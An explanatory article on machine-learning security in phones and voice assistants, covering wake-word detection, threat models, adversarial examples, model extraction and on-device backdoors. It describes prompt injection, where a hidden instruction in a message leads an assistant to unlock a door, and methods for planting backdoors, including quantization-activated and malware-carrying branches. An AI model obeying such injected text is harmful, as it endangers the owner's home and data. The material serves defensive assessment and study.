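# Security and safety of machine learning in phones and voice assistants

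## What runs on the phone, what runs in the cloud and who can attack it

Phones, smart speakers, watches and earphones contain machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from examples rather than on rules written by a programmer. One model checks a face at the lock screen, another sorts photographs, another detects the phrase that wakes a voice assistant, and larger ones answer questions and operate other apps. An on-device model is stored and runs on the user's own phone or speaker. Other models run on a company's servers, and a single feature often uses both kinds.

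The division of work between phone and cloud has shifted a lot since the first phone assistants. Siri arrived with the iPhone 4S in 2011, and in 2017 Apple still ran most of it in the cloud, including the main speech recognition, while the phone listened for "Hey Siri". By April 2026, Google's compact language model Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million Android devices, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). Apple released its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, with iOS 27 in September 2026. Mint's *Apple rolls out iOS 27 with redesigned Siri AI* describes it as an opt-in beta, initially in English, that can find details in a user's messages, emails and photos.

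Machine learning features in phones and voice assistants need ordinary device security, which controls who can read a file or start an action. They also need some defence against attackers who choose inputs carefully, because these attackers can often control a learned model's answer. A security assessment starts with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. Writing one requires knowing where each step of the feature runs.

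### One spoken request

Suppose an assistant can read messages aloud and unlock the front door, and its owner says, "Hey Siri, read me Maya's message, and if she's outside, let her in." The device generally picks up the speech through its microphone, detects the wake word and carries out actions in other apps. The language model often runs in the cloud, and speech recognition can run in either place. Most of the detail here comes from Apple's published descriptions.

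The microphone turns sound into a voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into numbers, 16,000 a second in Apple's 2017 account. Software then usually cuts the stream into short overlapping frames and computes a compact summary of the frequencies in each, according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The later steps use only these summaries, so a recogniser can detect words in a sound that means nothing to a person.

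The wake word, here "Hey Siri", is the phrase that makes the assistant start listening to a request. The device detects it without using the cloud. Apple describes the system, as of iOS 17, as a chain of checks. An always-on, low-power processor runs a small neural network over the incoming sound. For each frame of audio, the network outputs probabilities for 21 fragments of the seven speech sounds in the trigger phrases, plus silence and background. A second algorithm combines these over time into a score. Apple tunes this stage to miss few real wake words, so it accepts some false ones, and a larger model on the main processor scores each candidate again. On a personal device, another model compares the voice with a profile the owner recorded during set-up. A last check examines the whole utterance and can overrule the earlier decision.

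These checks exist to prevent false activations, in which an assistant starts to record when nobody said its wake word. Apple gives "seriously" and "cereal" as examples of similar-sounding words. Apple uses the voice comparison to reduce unwanted activations by other people, which is easier than proving who is speaking.

The assistant must then turn the sound into something a program can act on. The older way is speech recognition, in which a model transcribes the words and later steps receive only the text. A large audio-language model takes the sound directly, so it also receives tone of voice and background speech. MacRumors reports that Apple's stronger on-device model, for the iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone Air, can understand text, images and speech, and can generate speech. On other hardware, the audio may leave the phone. The February 2026 version of Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*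 says that Siri's settings show whether the device processes speech itself; if it does not, the audio goes to Apple's servers.

A language model then works out what the words ask for. This step is the most likely to run in the cloud. Apple's 2026 family lists two models for the device, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, and three for servers. Apple assigns "agentic tool use and complex reasoning" to the most capable server model. Reading a message aloud is the simpler part of the example, and Cyber Magazine's *Apple's Siri* quotes a January 2025 statement in which Apple listed reading unread messages as a task the user's device does by itself. Deciding from Maya's words whether to open a door takes several linked steps, so it is a likely task for the server. TechSpot noted that Google sends its full Gemini conversations on Android to the cloud.

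A language model produces only text or sound. To do anything else, it issues a tool call, a request that other software carries out, such as fetching Maya's last message or opening the lock. In Siri AI, a component that Apple (2026) calls the system orchestrator uses the Spotlight index to find the message and the App Toolbox to identify app tools that might help. The index and the Toolbox both work entirely on the device. Android's counterpart is AppFunctions, which lets apps offer functions to AI agents. In May, the Android Developers Blog (2026) invited developers to be among the first to ship them.

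Text found by a local search can still leave the phone. Apple says its software identifies the data a model needs and may send the request to Private Cloud Compute, its server system for heavier work, so Maya's message may well travel with the question. The owner can check afterwards by using the iPhone's privacy settings to export a report of the requests sent to those servers. When the answer comes back to the phone, a speech model converts it to audio, and everyone in the room hears the message.

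### One picture through a classifier

Many on-device classifiers, which are models that sort their input into categories, never contact a server, so the path from input to decision is shorter. In *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks and defences for on-device AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide this path into four layers: input handling, the model file, the software that runs it, and any hardware protection around it. One of their examples is an app that recognises traffic signs, simplified here to decide only whether a sign is a stop sign.

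The camera delivers perhaps 12 million pixels, each with a red, green and blue value. The app's own code shrinks the picture to the size the model expects, often 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves about one value for every 240 from the camera. It also rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1. This code sits outside the model, so someone who changes it can alter the decision without changing the model.

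The model file holds the parameters (the numbers the model learned in training), a description of the calculation that uses them, and extras such as the list of labels. It usually has a recognisable format, such as .tflite on Android or .mlmodel on Apple devices. To save space, developers often store the parameters in fewer bits, which is called quantization. Apple's wake-word detector uses 4 bits per parameter, so each parameter takes one of 16 values. For a model with 3 billion parameters, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file from 6 gigabytes to 1.5. The rounding also changes the model slightly, and Huang and colleagues list quantization among the ways to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Testers should therefore test the compressed file that ships, not the original.

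The runtime is the software on the phone that loads the model file, sets aside memory and sends the arithmetic to the main processor, the graphics chip or a dedicated neural chip. It normally does this in ordinary memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area that the rest of the device's software cannot read. A developer can run all of the model's layers inside a TEE, only some of them, or none, and any layers left outside run without that protection.

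The calculation produces a single number, the score z. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts z to a value between 0 and 1. If that value is above a threshold, say 0.5, the app announces a stop sign.

### How a small change moves the score

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. If the original picture is a list of numbers x, the attacker submits x + d, where every element of d is between -e and e. With e = 2/255, no colour value moves by more than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, so the change is hard to see.

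The simplest classifier shows why so little can be enough. Let the score be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Changing the input by d then changes the score by the sum of each weight times its element of d. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by e and raises every input with a negative weight by e. Each input now contributes a drop of e times the absolute size of its weight, and the drops add up:

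shift = e × (number of inputs) × (mean absolute weight)

A 224 × 224 colour picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If the mean absolute weight is 0.001, the score shifts by 2/255 × 150,528 × 0.001, or about 1.18. If the original score is 0.5, the sigmoid gives 0.62 and the app reports a stop sign. The change lowers the score to about −0.68, the sigmoid gives 0.34, and the app no longer reports a stop sign.

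Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If all the weights are equal in size and each element of d is randomly +e or −e with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.003. An attacker does better by knowing which way to push each input. The gradient gives this direction by listing how fast the score rises as each input rises. In the linear case, the gradient is the weights. In a deep network, it changes from picture to picture, so the attacker computes it, takes a small step and computes it again. The weights here are made up for this example, and a real network's score may be easier or harder to change.

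An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can calculate the gradient directly, while one with black-box access sees only the model's answers and has to estimate the gradient by trial. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports that an accurate estimate takes 1,000 queries or more, on services that often limit how many one user may send. The same definition applies to sound, with audio samples in place of pixels, but there e poorly predicts what a listener will notice, and black-box attacks generally need a stronger disturbance than white-box ones.

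Prompt injection is an attack on language models that requires neither a gradient nor a bound e. The attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads as data, such as a message or a web page, so that the model follows them. This works because the user's request and the fetched text reach the model as one stream, with no reliable marker of whose instructions have authority.

### Five attackers

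Huang and colleagues sort attackers by whether they manipulate the input, the model file or the running process. That suits a study of on-device models but leaves out the cloud, and builders and buyers usually start by considering who might attack.

An attacker who sends content can be anywhere and can target thousands of phones at once. The content can reach the models through anything they read, automatically or on request, which for Siri AI includes messages, emails, photos and the screen. The attacker can use prompt injection against the language model and adversarial examples against a picture filter, but cannot see the result directly unless the assistant sends something back.

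A person near the device can say the wake word or play a recording into the microphone, hold something up to the camera, or listen to a message read out through the loudspeaker. Distance is the main limit, because sound weakens as it travels and picks up echoes from walls and furniture. Wang and colleagues found that attackers in many cases had to be close to the device. Some attacks avoid this limit by hiding a command in music or sending it over a telephone line, so the attacker can be far away as long as the victim plays the sound aloud near the device.

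A hostile app may already be installed on the phone, but the operating system keeps apps out of one another's private data and gives system models some protection too. On Android, Gemini Nano runs inside a service called AICore, which Google isolates from most other software packages; the short list of exceptions can change only with a full system update. Apps share one copy of the model, but their requests run in isolation, according to AI Engineer's notes on a 2026 conference talk. A more promising opening for a hostile app is the assistant's use of context from other apps. Siri AI can draw on third-party apps whose developers connect them to Spotlight, so a hostile app connected this way could feed text to the model.

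The phone's owner has the most access to an on-device model, especially if the phone is rooted or jailbroken, meaning that somebody has removed the operating system's limits on access. The owner can unpack the app, look for the model file, read memory while the model runs and replace parts of the software. Anyone else holding the unlocked phone, such as a thief or a partner, belongs to the same category. They may know nothing about models and simply ask the assistant for what they want.

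The service provider receives whatever the phone sends. It also supplies the software and model updates, so it can affect the steps that run on the device. Under its February 2026 terms, Apple stores transcripts of Siri requests with a random identifier that changes several times an hour. It may keep the transcripts for up to two years and may review a subset.

Private Cloud Compute is meant to prevent even the provider from reading users' requests. In Apple's design, the servers keep no request data after answering, and no administrator has privileged access to a running machine. The servers must also prove what software they run by attestation, which is signed proof that another party can check. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) describes the system's extension to Google's data centres, on NVIDIA and Intel hardware. According to InfoQ (2026), the phone encrypts prompts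 sent there so that only a TEE on the server can decrypt them, and the answer also returns encrypted.

Apple alone approves the software that its phones will trust on those servers, so the promise depends on outside researchers inspecting the code that Apple publishes. Apple said in June that the Google-hosted version would gradually reach its full set of protections over the summer. Even with all of them in place, Apple may record the approximate size of a request, the feature that made it and how long it took.

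The example feature, which reads messages aloud and can unlock a door, gives each attacker something different to aim at.

| Attacker | Can reach | Could try | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who sends content | The text of a message | Hide an instruction to open the door | A rule that received text can never start the lock |
| Someone nearby | Microphone and loudspeaker | Call out a command through a window; overhear a message | Voice check; the lock asks for an unlocked phone |
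| Another app | Content and functions it shares with the assistant | Plant misleading text for the assistant to find | App isolation; the owner's choice of connected apps |
| The owner, or a person holding the phone | The model file and memory; the assistant itself | Copy the model; ask for the messages and the door | A TEE for the model; a fresh face or code check for the door |
| The service provider | Requests that leave the phone; updates | Read messages; learn when the door opens | On-device processing; attested servers |

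If a feature only reads messages aloud, a hostile message can mislead the listener, but a neighbour overhearing is probably the more ordinary worry. The ranking changes once the same model can issue a tool call to a lock, because a sender on another continent may then be able to open the house. The threat in the top row of the table becomes the one to settle before release.

### Whose phone it is

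"Attacking the model" can refer to two very different situations. In one, the attacker owns the phone, so every protection runs on hardware the attacker physically controls. The victim is someone else, such as a developer whose model is copied or a bank that relies on its app to check whether a face is live. If an owner alters the traffic-sign model on their own phone, the only people endangered are those on the same road.

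In the other case, the victim owns the phone and the attacker never touches it. The attacker can't reach the model file without getting altered software onto the device. Huang and colleagues describe how an attacker might do this by taking the traffic-sign app apart, planting a backdoor in its model, reassembling it and later sticking the trigger on real signs. The attack works only if drivers install the altered copy. Huang and colleagues conclude more generally that many published attacks on on-device models rely on strong assumptions about deployment, and that existing defences are partial and require substantial resources.

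Copying a model can harm people other than its developer, because copies of the same version of an app often carry the same parameters. An attacker can install the app on their own phone, extract the model, compute the perturbation d with full white-box access, and send x + d to a victim whose phone nobody has tampered with. They can't prepare the attack this way if the model stays on a server. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that white-box attacks were ineffective against commercial assistants whose internals the attacker could not see, and that Siri, Google Assistant and Samsung's Bixby resisted attacks better than the earlier literature suggested. Apple has since rebuilt Siri and put larger models on the phone, so neither finding can be assumed to still hold without a new test.

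## Checking whether a model can be copied from the phone

Model extraction means getting a usable copy of a model from an app or device. Developers can make copying slow and awkward, but researchers have found weaknesses in every kind of protection covered below. A useful check therefore estimates how much work copying takes and what someone would gain from it.

### What a copy is worth

The direct loss from a copied model is money. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much a thief saves by not licensing or training a model. At the time, Face++, which sells face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline. In the paper's example, a company training its own model would spend about $772,000, of which $725,000 is a year's pay for five engineers. These are rough estimates because they rely on list prices and median salaries.

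A copy also helps an attacker who only wants to prepare adversarial examples, because they can test them on the copy without the developer seeing the failed attempts. Sun and colleagues found 1,468 apps with on-device models, of which 872 offered liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a living person and not a photograph. One liveness model appeared in 81 apps, so anyone who learned to fool it in one app could try the same method on the other 80.

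An attacker may need only an approximate copy of a model to attack the original. In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues tested this on an app that estimates whether a face is smiling. Without examining its model file, they ran the app's own code on a large set of face photographs, recorded the answers and trained a substitute model to imitate them. They computed adversarial examples against the substitute and tried them on the app's model. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal, was 11% when the substitute was trained on 3,000 photographs and 42% when it was trained on 24,000. The test covered one app and one simple method of computing adversarial examples, but it shows that an attacker can get some of the benefit of a copy without seeing the parameters.

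If a model's copy protection fails, few other defences designed for phones remain. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025. About half of the defence papers dealt with model theft. Roughly a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, but the review found no papers on defending against them.

### Routes to a copy

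The easiest route is the app package, an archive that anyone can download and unpack. Early tools recognised model files by the endings of their names, but Sun and colleagues checked 100 apps by hand and found 24 that followed no clear naming convention. Their scanner, ModelXRay, also looks at folder names, file sizes and the machine-learning libraries in the package. It then tests for encryption by measuring each file's entropy, a measure of how evenly the file uses the 256 possible byte values:

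H = −Σ p(b) × log₂ p(b)

Here p(b) is the share of bytes with value b. If every value is equally common, each p(b) is 1/256 and H reaches its maximum of 8 bits. Unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers treated 7.99 or more as a sign of encryption after ruling out compressed files, which also score high. A developer can run the same calculation on a release build in a few minutes.

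An attacker can get around encryption of the stored model file by reading the phone's memory. The app has to decrypt the model before the phone can calculate with it, so memory temporarily holds an unencrypted copy. ModelXtractor, a second tool from the same team, runs the app on the attacker's own phone and saves the model from memory. In 12 of the paper's 15 listed extractions, the tool captured the model just as the app was freeing the memory, which suggests that the decrypted copy had stayed there for as long as the app needed it. Extra layers of encryption helped little. One loan app encrypted each of its models, bundled them together and encrypted the bundle again, but ModelXtractor still recovered the contents.

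A third method is to run the model through the app's own code instead of extracting the file. DeMistify, a tool built by Ren and colleagues, finds the few functions through which the rest of the app calls the model. It works out their order and the inputs they take, then calls them with the attacker's own pictures. Licence checks are usually inside those functions, and they pass because the genuine app is running with its genuine licence. The attacker gets a working service that can be queried without limit. The method works despite custom file formats and scrambled code because the tool doesn't need to interpret either.

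Some developers compile the model into machine code, so there is no model file to find. Huang and colleagues describe REDLC, a tool that works on the output of TVM, a compiler for machine-learning models. REDLC recovers the sequence of operations from the machine code and regenerates a model that an attacker can train further. This copy is more useful to an attacker than the phone's version, which normally only runs inference and so doesn't compute the gradients that white-box attacks need.

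An attacker who can't read the memory may still be able to infer a model's structure from how the hardware behaves. In one attack that Huang and colleagues review, researchers recorded a phone's power use while it ran known models, then trained a predictor on the recordings to infer the structure of an unknown model from its power trace. Another attack, DeepCache, monitors which parts of the processor's shared cache a model uses. Knowing the structure is much less than having a full copy, but it helps an attacker build a better substitute.

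These hardware attacks have not worked well outside the laboratory. In *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) reran DeepSniffer, which infers a model's structure from memory traffic. They reproduced the published results but couldn't get the tool to work on models from real apps. It also needs retraining for different devices. An attacker generally needs to run a process alongside the victim's or share memory with it, and recording the hardware activity makes discovery more likely. For most apps, the package, the memory and the app's own code are better places for an assessor to start.

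### What the app-store counts found

Three studies measured how often these routes work on Android apps. They counted different things, so the percentages in the table are not directly comparable.

| Study | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 apps with models, out of 46,753 from one US and two Chinese stores | Model file not encrypted | 602 apps (41%) |
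| Sun and colleagues | 29 apps whose encrypted model the testers got running | Decrypted model read from memory | 18 apps (62%) |
| Ren and colleagues | 1,511 popular Google Play apps with models, September 2021 | The app's model answered the testers' own inputs correctly | 1,250 apps (83%) |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 16,500 models in 210,000 app packages, 2020 to 2023 | Plain model file in the package | 49% of all models, 34% after removing duplicates |
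| Nayan and colleagues | 10 encrypted models | Complete model read from memory | None |

A safer estimate from the study by Sun and colleagues is that models can be copied from 949 of the 1,468 apps that contain them, or 65%. This total includes the 602 apps with no protection and the 347 that use one of the extracted models with the same protection. The abstract gives a 66% extraction rate for protected apps, which would raise the total to about 80% if it applied to all 866 apps that encrypted their models. The sample is too small to support that extrapolation. The researchers tried 82 apps, many chosen because their models were widely used, and got the model running in 29. They extracted it from 18 of those, which is 62%, so the printed 66% looks like a slip.

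The results also depend on the mix of stores. Two Chinese stores supplied 1,290 of the 1,468 apps, and developers there encrypted their models more often. On Google Play, only 47 of 178 apps encrypted their models, leaving 74% with unencrypted ones.

DeMistify's 83% success rate measures something different from the earlier figures, because the tool doesn't usually produce a model file. It succeeded on 92% of apps with custom model formats, 68% of apps with plain models and 45% of the 85 apps with encrypted ones. Plain models should be the easiest target, so the ranking probably reflects which software the tool handles well. Ren and colleagues examined 50 of the failures and attributed most to limits in their analysis tools. Five of the apps had no local model. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a developer's protection worked.

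The same caution applies to the ten failures at the bottom of the table. Some apps didn't run under the testing tool, some never started the model, and others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. An attacker who already has an account with the targeted bank wouldn't face the account problem. ModelXtractor also recognises only certain formats and had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory.

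In the newest of the three collections, from 2020 to 2023, Nayan and colleagues found that the share of models they could simply unpack rose over those years, even though developers had more protections to choose from. Duplicates inflate the overall figure, since the 16,500 files contained only about 3,000 distinct models. All three collections predate most of the large language models that phones now carry. Huang and colleagues noted in 2026 that on-device security research still concentrated on image classification.

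### What each protection costs and how it fails

Encrypting the stored model adds the least overhead of any protection. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds using AES, a standard cipher. The main value of encryption is probably that it stops people from unpacking thousands of apps to collect models in bulk. It stops protecting a model once the decrypted copy is in memory, or earlier if the developer ships the key with the app. Sun and colleagues found unprotected licence files in app packages. In 60 cases, apps from different companies used the same licence, and in one case 12 companies shared it. Some of that sharing may have been legitimate.

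Obfuscation rearranges or disguises the model so that a copied file is hard to understand. ModelObfuscator, one such tool, renames parts of the network, hides parameters and adds layers that serve no purpose. Huang and colleagues reported that it adds about 1% to the time per calculation, 20% to memory use and 3 to 60 megabytes to the package size. Its developers later showed that an attacker could undo it by watching the app run. Their replacement, DynaMO, cut the share of weights that such an attacker recovered from 99% to 53%, but used 28% more memory. Obfuscation is limited because the disguised model must still give the same answers as the original, and calculating them leaves traces. An attacker who only wants the answers can run the disguised model as it is.

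Model authorization ties a model to one app. Under MMGuard, the app derives a key from its own and its owner's signature information, and the model gives useless output without that key. When the app starts, it also checks the model's hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and refuses an altered copy. MMGuard added 449 milliseconds to start-up on average, an increase of 50% to 69%, and worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps. The checks run in software on the attacker's phone, so the attacker can study and change them. They would probably not stop an attacker who uses the model through the genuine app, as DeMistify does, because that app has the right key.

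A trusted execution environment (TEE) moves the secret into protected hardware. Running the whole model there gives the strongest protection, but the protected memory is small and the graphics and neural chips are hard to reach from inside the TEE. In 2020, Sun and colleagues considered this approach impractical for phones, partly because 54% of the apps in their sample used the graphics chip. Newer designs have made it more practical. TZ-LLM, for example, runs an entire language model in the TEE and connects it to the neural chip. Huang and colleagues report that it takes 5% to 28% longer to produce the first piece of the answer than a model running outside the TEE, and generates the rest 1% to 5% more slowly.

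To save time, many designs put only part of the model in the TEE and run the heavy arithmetic on the ordinary graphics chip. The chip receives disguised weights, and the TEE corrects its results. ArrowMatch, an attack on language models protected in this way, recovered the private weights by comparing the disguised weights with public ones.

Companies often make a private language model by fine-tuning a public one, which means adjusting its weights slightly. Each row of weights is a list of numbers, so it has a length and a direction. Suppose the public model contains the row (3, 4) and fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 4.0). The TEE disguises the private row by multiplying it by a secret number, say 5, and shuffling it among the others. The graphics chip then holds (15.5, 20.0). Multiplying the row by 5 changes its length but not its direction, so an attacker can compare its direction with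 those of the public rows. The cosine of the angle between (15.5, 20.0) and (3, 4) is 0.9999, where 1 means the same direction. For a different public row, such as (4, −3), it is 0.02. The attacker now knows which public row this one came from, and shrinking it to that row's length gives about (3.06, 3.95), within about 1% of the secret. Real disguises and attacks are more complicated, but the weakness is the same, because fine-tuning changes directions so little that an attacker can match the disguised rows to the public ones.

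The ArrowMatch paper also proposes a repair, ArrowCloak, which randomises the directions inside the TEE before anything leaves it. It takes 46% more time than an undisguised split, and restoring the true results accounts for about 41% of its running time. Other partial designs may need a lot of engineering before they protect anything. ShadowNet requires the developer to prepare and split the model, choose a disguise, generate weights for the protected part and write two cooperating programs. Nayan and colleagues reproduced its results on the models from the original paper but couldn't test it on the models they had collected from real apps.

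Some schemes keep only a tiny, secret part of the model in hardware. NNSplitter stores 0.002% of the weights there, or 200 weights in a model with 10 million parameters, and without them the model's accuracy falls to 10%. The two parts must still be combined whenever the app uses the model, so an attacker who observes the process may be able to recover the full model.

Watermarking helps a model's owner prove that a suspected copy came from their model. THEMIS, a tool for models already in apps, changes selected parameters so that the model gives prearranged answers to certain inputs. The owner can then test a suspected copy with those inputs without opening the file. THEMIS worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, but accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by as much as 12.8 percentage points when the owner had no labelled data. A thief can damage the evidence by converting the model to another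 format or by altering its answers before users see them. Watermarking can't prevent copying or attacks developed using the copy, so it suits an owner who is ready to bring a claim.

### What the platforms offer developers

Core ML, Apple's framework for running models in iPhone apps, can encrypt a model with AES. Samsung's Knox does the same for several model formats on its phones. According to Nayan and colleagues, both decrypt the model into device memory before use, so encryption at rest no longer protects it at that point. Most of the other industry tools they reviewed work with only one framework or one company's products, which may explain why so many Android models still ship unencrypted.

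A developer can also avoid shipping a model with the app. An app that calls Gemini Nano through AICore has no language model in its package to copy, though the developer's prompts and any other models in the app still need checking. Downloading a model after installation keeps it out of the package, but the phone's owner still receives it.

Neither choice gives developers an easy way to run their own models inside protected hardware. Huang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that mobile platforms still lacked a widely adopted system for this, because such a system needs coordinated support across model formats, software libraries and several kinds of chip.

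Anyone releasing an app on both iPhone and Android should check both versions, because encrypting the model in the iPhone app does little good if the Android package contains the same model unencrypted. Huang and colleagues cite a study of iPhone apps that used the companion Android apps as stand-ins to prepare adversarial attacks.

### Which models to protect

A team can test its own release in the order an attacker would probably follow. First it unpacks the app and looks for model files. Then it runs the app on a rooted phone it owns and checks how long an unencrypted model stays in memory. Finally, it tries to call the model with outside inputs. Sun and colleagues allowed two hours per app and needed less than one hour for some camera apps. If the team can copy its model within two hours, it should expect that a motivated stranger can too.

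Some models aren't worth protecting, and the team can treat them as public from the start. For example, a thief gains little by copying a background remover adapted from a free model, and an attacker can study the free original anyway. The team can put the money saved on secrecy into testing the model against altered inputs. Anything that would cause harm if published, such as access keys, should not be stored in or alongside such a model.

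Models that are expensive to build and have to work offline justify stronger protection. Encryption with a key tied to the app is a sensible minimum, because it prevents bulk collection of models and adds only a small delay. A trusted execution environment (TEE) makes sense when a copy would be worth weeks of a specialist's time. A language model fine-tuned from a public one needs obfuscation that hides the directions of its weight vectors as well as their sizes. Protection against copying doesn't guarantee protection against tampering, which needs a separate test.

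A model belongs on a server if a security decision depends on keeping it secret, or if its training data were sensitive, since a copy can help an attacker find out whose records were in that data. In 2020, developers tended to do the opposite. Sun and colleagues found 1,341 apps that used models on servers, none for a security-critical purpose, while liveness and face checks ran on phones. Running these checks on the phone is quicker, works without a connection, and is more private because the user's face data stays there. A server must also limit queries, because an attacker can use its answers to train a substitute model.

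A lender could reasonably run a quick liveness check on the phone and a second one on its server before it pays out a loan. The second check should use a different model, since a face altered to fool the phone's copy would probably fool an identical model on the server.

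## Checking whether a model can be altered on the phone

Model tampering means changing a model's file, or the code that supplies its input, after the developer has released it. Anyone who can copy a model can try to edit the copy, but the edit harms other people only if the altered version runs on their phones or a company trusts its answers. An assessor needs to know what each kind of change looks like in a test and how an altered model could reach a victim.

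### An added branch that waits for a trigger

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by training a model on doctored examples. Released phone models normally don't support further training, so Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, avoided it altogether. They unpacked a finished model, attached a small second network that looks for a trigger object, and joined the two at the output. Let f(x) be the original model's answer, t the answer the attacker wants, and m a switch that is 1 when the small network detects the trigger and 0 otherwise. The altered model then gives:

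output = m × t + (1 − m) × f(x)

For an ordinary picture, m is 0 and the model gives its original answer. The added network had 30,625 parameters, compared with 3.5 million in the smallest model the researchers altered.

Thirty people each took 12 photographs to test the trigger detector, nine of them showing a trigger object. The abstract gives a success rate of 93.5%, but this is the detector's accuracy on its best trigger, a warning icon on a phone screen, and it also counts ordinary photographs that the detector correctly ignored. The share of trigger photographs that set off the backdoor is closer to an attack success rate. It was 89% for the icon, 73% for a face mask and 58% for a handwritten letter T.

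Normal accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points across five common image models, because the detector sometimes triggered by mistake. A developer could easily overlook a drop that small, but it means that at least 18 to 28 answers changed on the 2,000 test pictures. A tester who compared the suspect model's answers with the original model's, picture by picture, would notice.

*MalModel* (Hua, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar branch to hide malware. It spreads the malicious code across the model's parameters and alters the machine-learning library inside the app. When the trigger appears, the library reassembles the code and runs it, while the model still gives its normal answers. The detectors for blur, reflections and eyeglasses were 93% to 97% accurate on public image collections, some with artificial effects, but were not tested on photographs that users had taken.

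The loss of accuracy depends on how much malware is hidden in the model file. The researchers tried hiding seven malware samples in each of seven models. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point or less in 43 of the 49 combinations and dropped below 1% in three. In the other three, the malware didn't fit. None of the antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged the altered apps, although 22 to 38 of them recognised each sample when it was not hidden.

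Loading time is a better clue. The smallest sample, 514 kilobytes, added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the app's model loading time, and the largest added more than 4 seconds. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the added branch is conspicuous to anyone who inspects the network's structure. They also warn that the method may not suit models with 8-bit parameters, which have less room for hidden data.

A scan for strange branches would miss a backdoor that leaves the model's structure unchanged, such as BARWM, which Wei, Fan and colleagues present in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025). Huang and colleagues explain that BARWM rebuilds the phone model in a form that supports training and then adjusts the existing parameters. The trigger is a faint pattern computed separately for each picture, and Wei's team found it much harder to see than DeepPayload's. It is easy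 to add to an image file but probably hard to put in front of a camera. BARWM therefore seems a bigger concern for apps that accept uploaded pictures, while a visible sticker is better suited to attacking a road sign.

### A backdoor that quantization switches on

Quantization rounds a model's parameters, so many slightly different full-precision models become the same compressed model. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) trained a model with a backdoor, then retrained the full-precision version to ignore the backdoor's trigger while keeping its parameters close enough to the old ones that they still rounded to nearly the same values. A developer who receives this model finds no working backdoor in it, but converting it for the phone activates the backdoor.

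A simplified example shows how rounding can do this. Suppose the converter rounds to the nearest hundredth, so a parameter of 0.106 becomes 0.11, a rise of 0.004. If 1,000 such parameters each multiply an input of 0.5, the score rises by 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.004 = 2. A picture with the trigger might then score −1 in the full-precision model and +1 on the phone. The sigmoid turns those scores into 0.27 and 0.73, on opposite sides of a 0.5 threshold. Rounding errors normally cancel out, but the attacker has arranged these to add up.

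Ma and colleagues tested three network designs on handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. They converted the models to 8 bits with two standard tools, Google's TensorFlow Lite (now called LiteRT) and PyTorch Mobile. After conversion, the attack success rate was close to 100%, and the models behaved normally on pictures without the trigger. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the full-precision models. Two of them also missed the backdoor in the converted models, where it was active.

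The datasets were small and the tools date from 2021, but newer tools may not remove the problem. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed to the researchers that adjusting the converter couldn't fix it, because the cause is rounding after training in general. The researchers recommend adding a little random noise to the full-precision parameters before conversion, which disturbs the arrangement of rounding errors. Comparing the full-precision and converted models on ordinary pictures is a weak check, because both classify those correctly.

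### Edited parameters and edited code

An attacker can also directly rewrite a few existing parameters, which is called an adversarial weight attack. Qi (2022), in *Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, noted that earlier versions relied heavily on gradients to choose which parameters to overwrite. TYPHON, an attack published in 2026, builds a writable copy of the phone model and calculates the new values without gradients or training.

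According to Huang and colleagues, TYPHON can either degrade a model or give it a backdoor while preserving its performance on ordinary inputs. Their review includes no success rate or accuracy figure, and two of them also developed the attack. According to the review, the hard part is finding the few parameters that matter in a large network. Such an edit adds no branch and leaves the file size unchanged, so a structural scan would probably miss it, but the file's hash would change.

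The hash doesn't change if the attacker edits only the code that prepares the input. Sang and colleagues took Android apps apart, inserted code that changed how they resized, rotated or rescaled pictures, and reassembled the apps. Huang and colleagues report that this affected the models' performance and speed, again without giving figures.

In the traffic-sign app, for example, altered code might divide the colour values by the wrong number, so every picture reaches the model far too dark or too bright. To catch this, a tester has to send known pictures through the whole app, because testing the model file alone would not reveal the error.

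### How an altered model reaches a victim

Researchers most often test attacks that use a repackaged app, like the altered traffic-sign reader described earlier. The attacker has to persuade people to install it from outside the official store, but someone holding a victim's unlocked Android phone can install it directly. The altered copy has a different signature, so that person must first remove the genuine app, which normally erases its data. The owner may notice only an unexpected request to log in again.

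A poisoned model from a public repository or an outside supplier can reach many more phones, because the developer puts it into the genuine app. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model or publishes it for download. Many apps share models. One study found the same liveness model in 81 apps, so a single bad supplier could affect every app that uses its model.

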